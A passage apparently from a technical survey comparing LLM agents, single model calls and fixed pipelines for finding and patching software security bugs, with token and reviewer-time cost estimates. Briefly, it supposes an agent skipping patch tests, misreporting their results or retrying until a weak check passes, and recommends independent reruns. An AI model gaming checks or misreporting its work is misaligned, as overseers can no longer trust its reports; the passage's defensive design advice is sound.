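Many of the stronger systems combine the designs. In EVIDENT, the model explores the kernel freely to build a harness, but only the checks and the analyser can dismiss a warning. In SecPatRec, an agent finds the roles, and code works out the calls between them, but nothing checks the roles.

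OSS-CRS offers this arrangement as a general platform. Each bug-finding or patching system runs in its own containers and can use any mixture of agents and fixed steps. All model requests pass through a gateway, which refuses any that would exceed the system's budget. To test a patch, the system calls three standard commands. The first restores a saved copy of the compiled program, applies the patch and rebuilds it. The second reruns the crash input, and the third runs the project's tests. Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to this platform and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in 8 open-source projects.

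These commands help an agent improve its patch, but they guarantee nothing if the agent can skip them or misreport the result. The pipeline should run them again on every submitted patch, from a clean copy the agent could not edit. Because the platform gives each system the same targets and a fixed budget, it could also support the controlled comparison that the competition could not provide.

The agent's steps will differ between runs, so the pipeline should log the answer and the evidence for it, as it would for a bounded call. A weak check is riskier with an agent, because the agent can try many times to pass it.

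### When each design is worth using

Token savings alone rarely justify building a pipeline for one job. IAL-Scan called the model only for the 264 projects with candidates, which took about 1.1 million tokens. Running Codex on all 6,549 repositories, at its average of 141,900 tokens each, would have taken about 930 million. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the difference is about $4,600, which would pay for 46 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Describing eight agent frameworks in code probably took longer.

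Counting reviewers' time can change the comparison. If each false alarm took half an hour to dismiss, the 83 to 90 that Codex raised on the 264 projects would add 42 to 45 hours of work, compared with 3 hours for IAL-Scan's six. A team that repeated the search every month would have to pay for Codex and review its false alarms again each time, while most of the pipeline's cost is a one-time expense.

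A single request is enough when the code is small and someone will check the whole answer anyway. In the security-pattern test, it was also cheaper with every model for codebases below roughly 9,000 tokens.

An agent is the better choice for a few unfamiliar projects, or when nobody can list the steps in advance. It works best when its findings come with evidence that a machine can confirm, such as an input that crashes the program, because a wrong claim then wastes only computing time. It is a poor choice for deciding which warnings to discard.

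A fixed pipeline makes the most sense when the same narrow question comes up thousands of times, code can list the candidates, and a strong check exists for the answers. It also suits teams that must show later how they reached each result. If the candidates depend on conventions that differ between projects, an agent can search for candidates first, and the pipeline can treat each one as unverified until a check accepts it.
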